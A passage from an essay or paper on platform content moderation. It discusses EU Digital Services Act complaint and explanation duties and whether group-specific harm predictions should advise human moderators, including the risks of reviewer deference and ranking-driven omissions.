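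Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. A platform cannot decide these complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. People who reported a post can complain if the platform left it up, so the article helps targets of abuse as well as authors. Article 21 also gives them access to independent dispute bodies. Small companies are generally exempt from both articles.

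These duties work best against a platform that blames its community for a decision, because the platform has to explain its own decision. They are less certain to expose a platform that chose convenient groups. Article 17 does not expressly require the platform to name the groups whose predicted opinions it used, although the person who posted the content could argue that those groups are among the facts behind the decision. The platform also has to give its reasons only to that person, not to a reader whose filter hid the content. Article 17 does not address harassers who use predictions to choose insults.

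An appeal is useful only if the reviewer can reach a different conclusion. A reviewer who first sees "62% of Muslims would find this harmful" may just agree with the prediction. It would be safer for the reviewer to read the post, apply the written rule and record a decision before seeing any score. Reviewers also need context. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that Facebook, to protect privacy, withheld surrounding comments and accompanying photos from moderators judging hate speech.

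### Predictions as advice to human moderators

Group predictions are easier to defend when moderators use them to choose which comments to review rather than to decide what to do about them. In a scenario from *Jury Learning*, the owner of a news-sharing site first tests her jury model without showing its predictions to users. Once she and representatives of her community trust it, they use it only to decide which comments human moderators should read first.

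Such advice could supply knowledge that a moderator lacks. A comment with predicted harm of 0.62 for Muslims and 0.38 for others may contain an insult that outsiders don't recognise. The moderator could look up the phrase or ask a Muslim colleague about it. If outsiders object to a word more than members do, the group may have reclaimed it, and the moderator should check before deleting anything. Predictions that are often wrong are better used as advice, because a false alarm then takes up only a few minutes of attention, which is much less serious than a wrongful removal.

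Lai and colleagues also propose using their profiles to send uncertain cases to the moderators whose judgment the software is least likely to reproduce. This would add a different view in the cases where the model is most likely to be missing one. But if the profiles mostly reflect group identity, moderators from small groups could have to read far more abuse than their colleagues.

Group-specific harm predictions can end up determining moderation outcomes even when they are meant only as advice. If users report 2,000 comments a day and moderators have time to read 500, ranking the comments by predicted harm decides which 1,500 go unread. Tired moderators may also start to follow the score automatically. A platform could reduce the first problem by having moderators spend part of their time on randomly chosen comments, which would also show what the ranking misses.

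The experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that moderators would respond to information about a community, but it does not show that their decisions would improve. A platform could test this by showing predictions to a random half of its moderators and having both halves judge the same comments under the same written rule. Members of the affected groups, trained in that rule, would judge the comments separately. If moderators who saw predictions caught more coded insults without deleting more jokes, reclaimed words or criticism of leaders, the predictions would be worth keeping.
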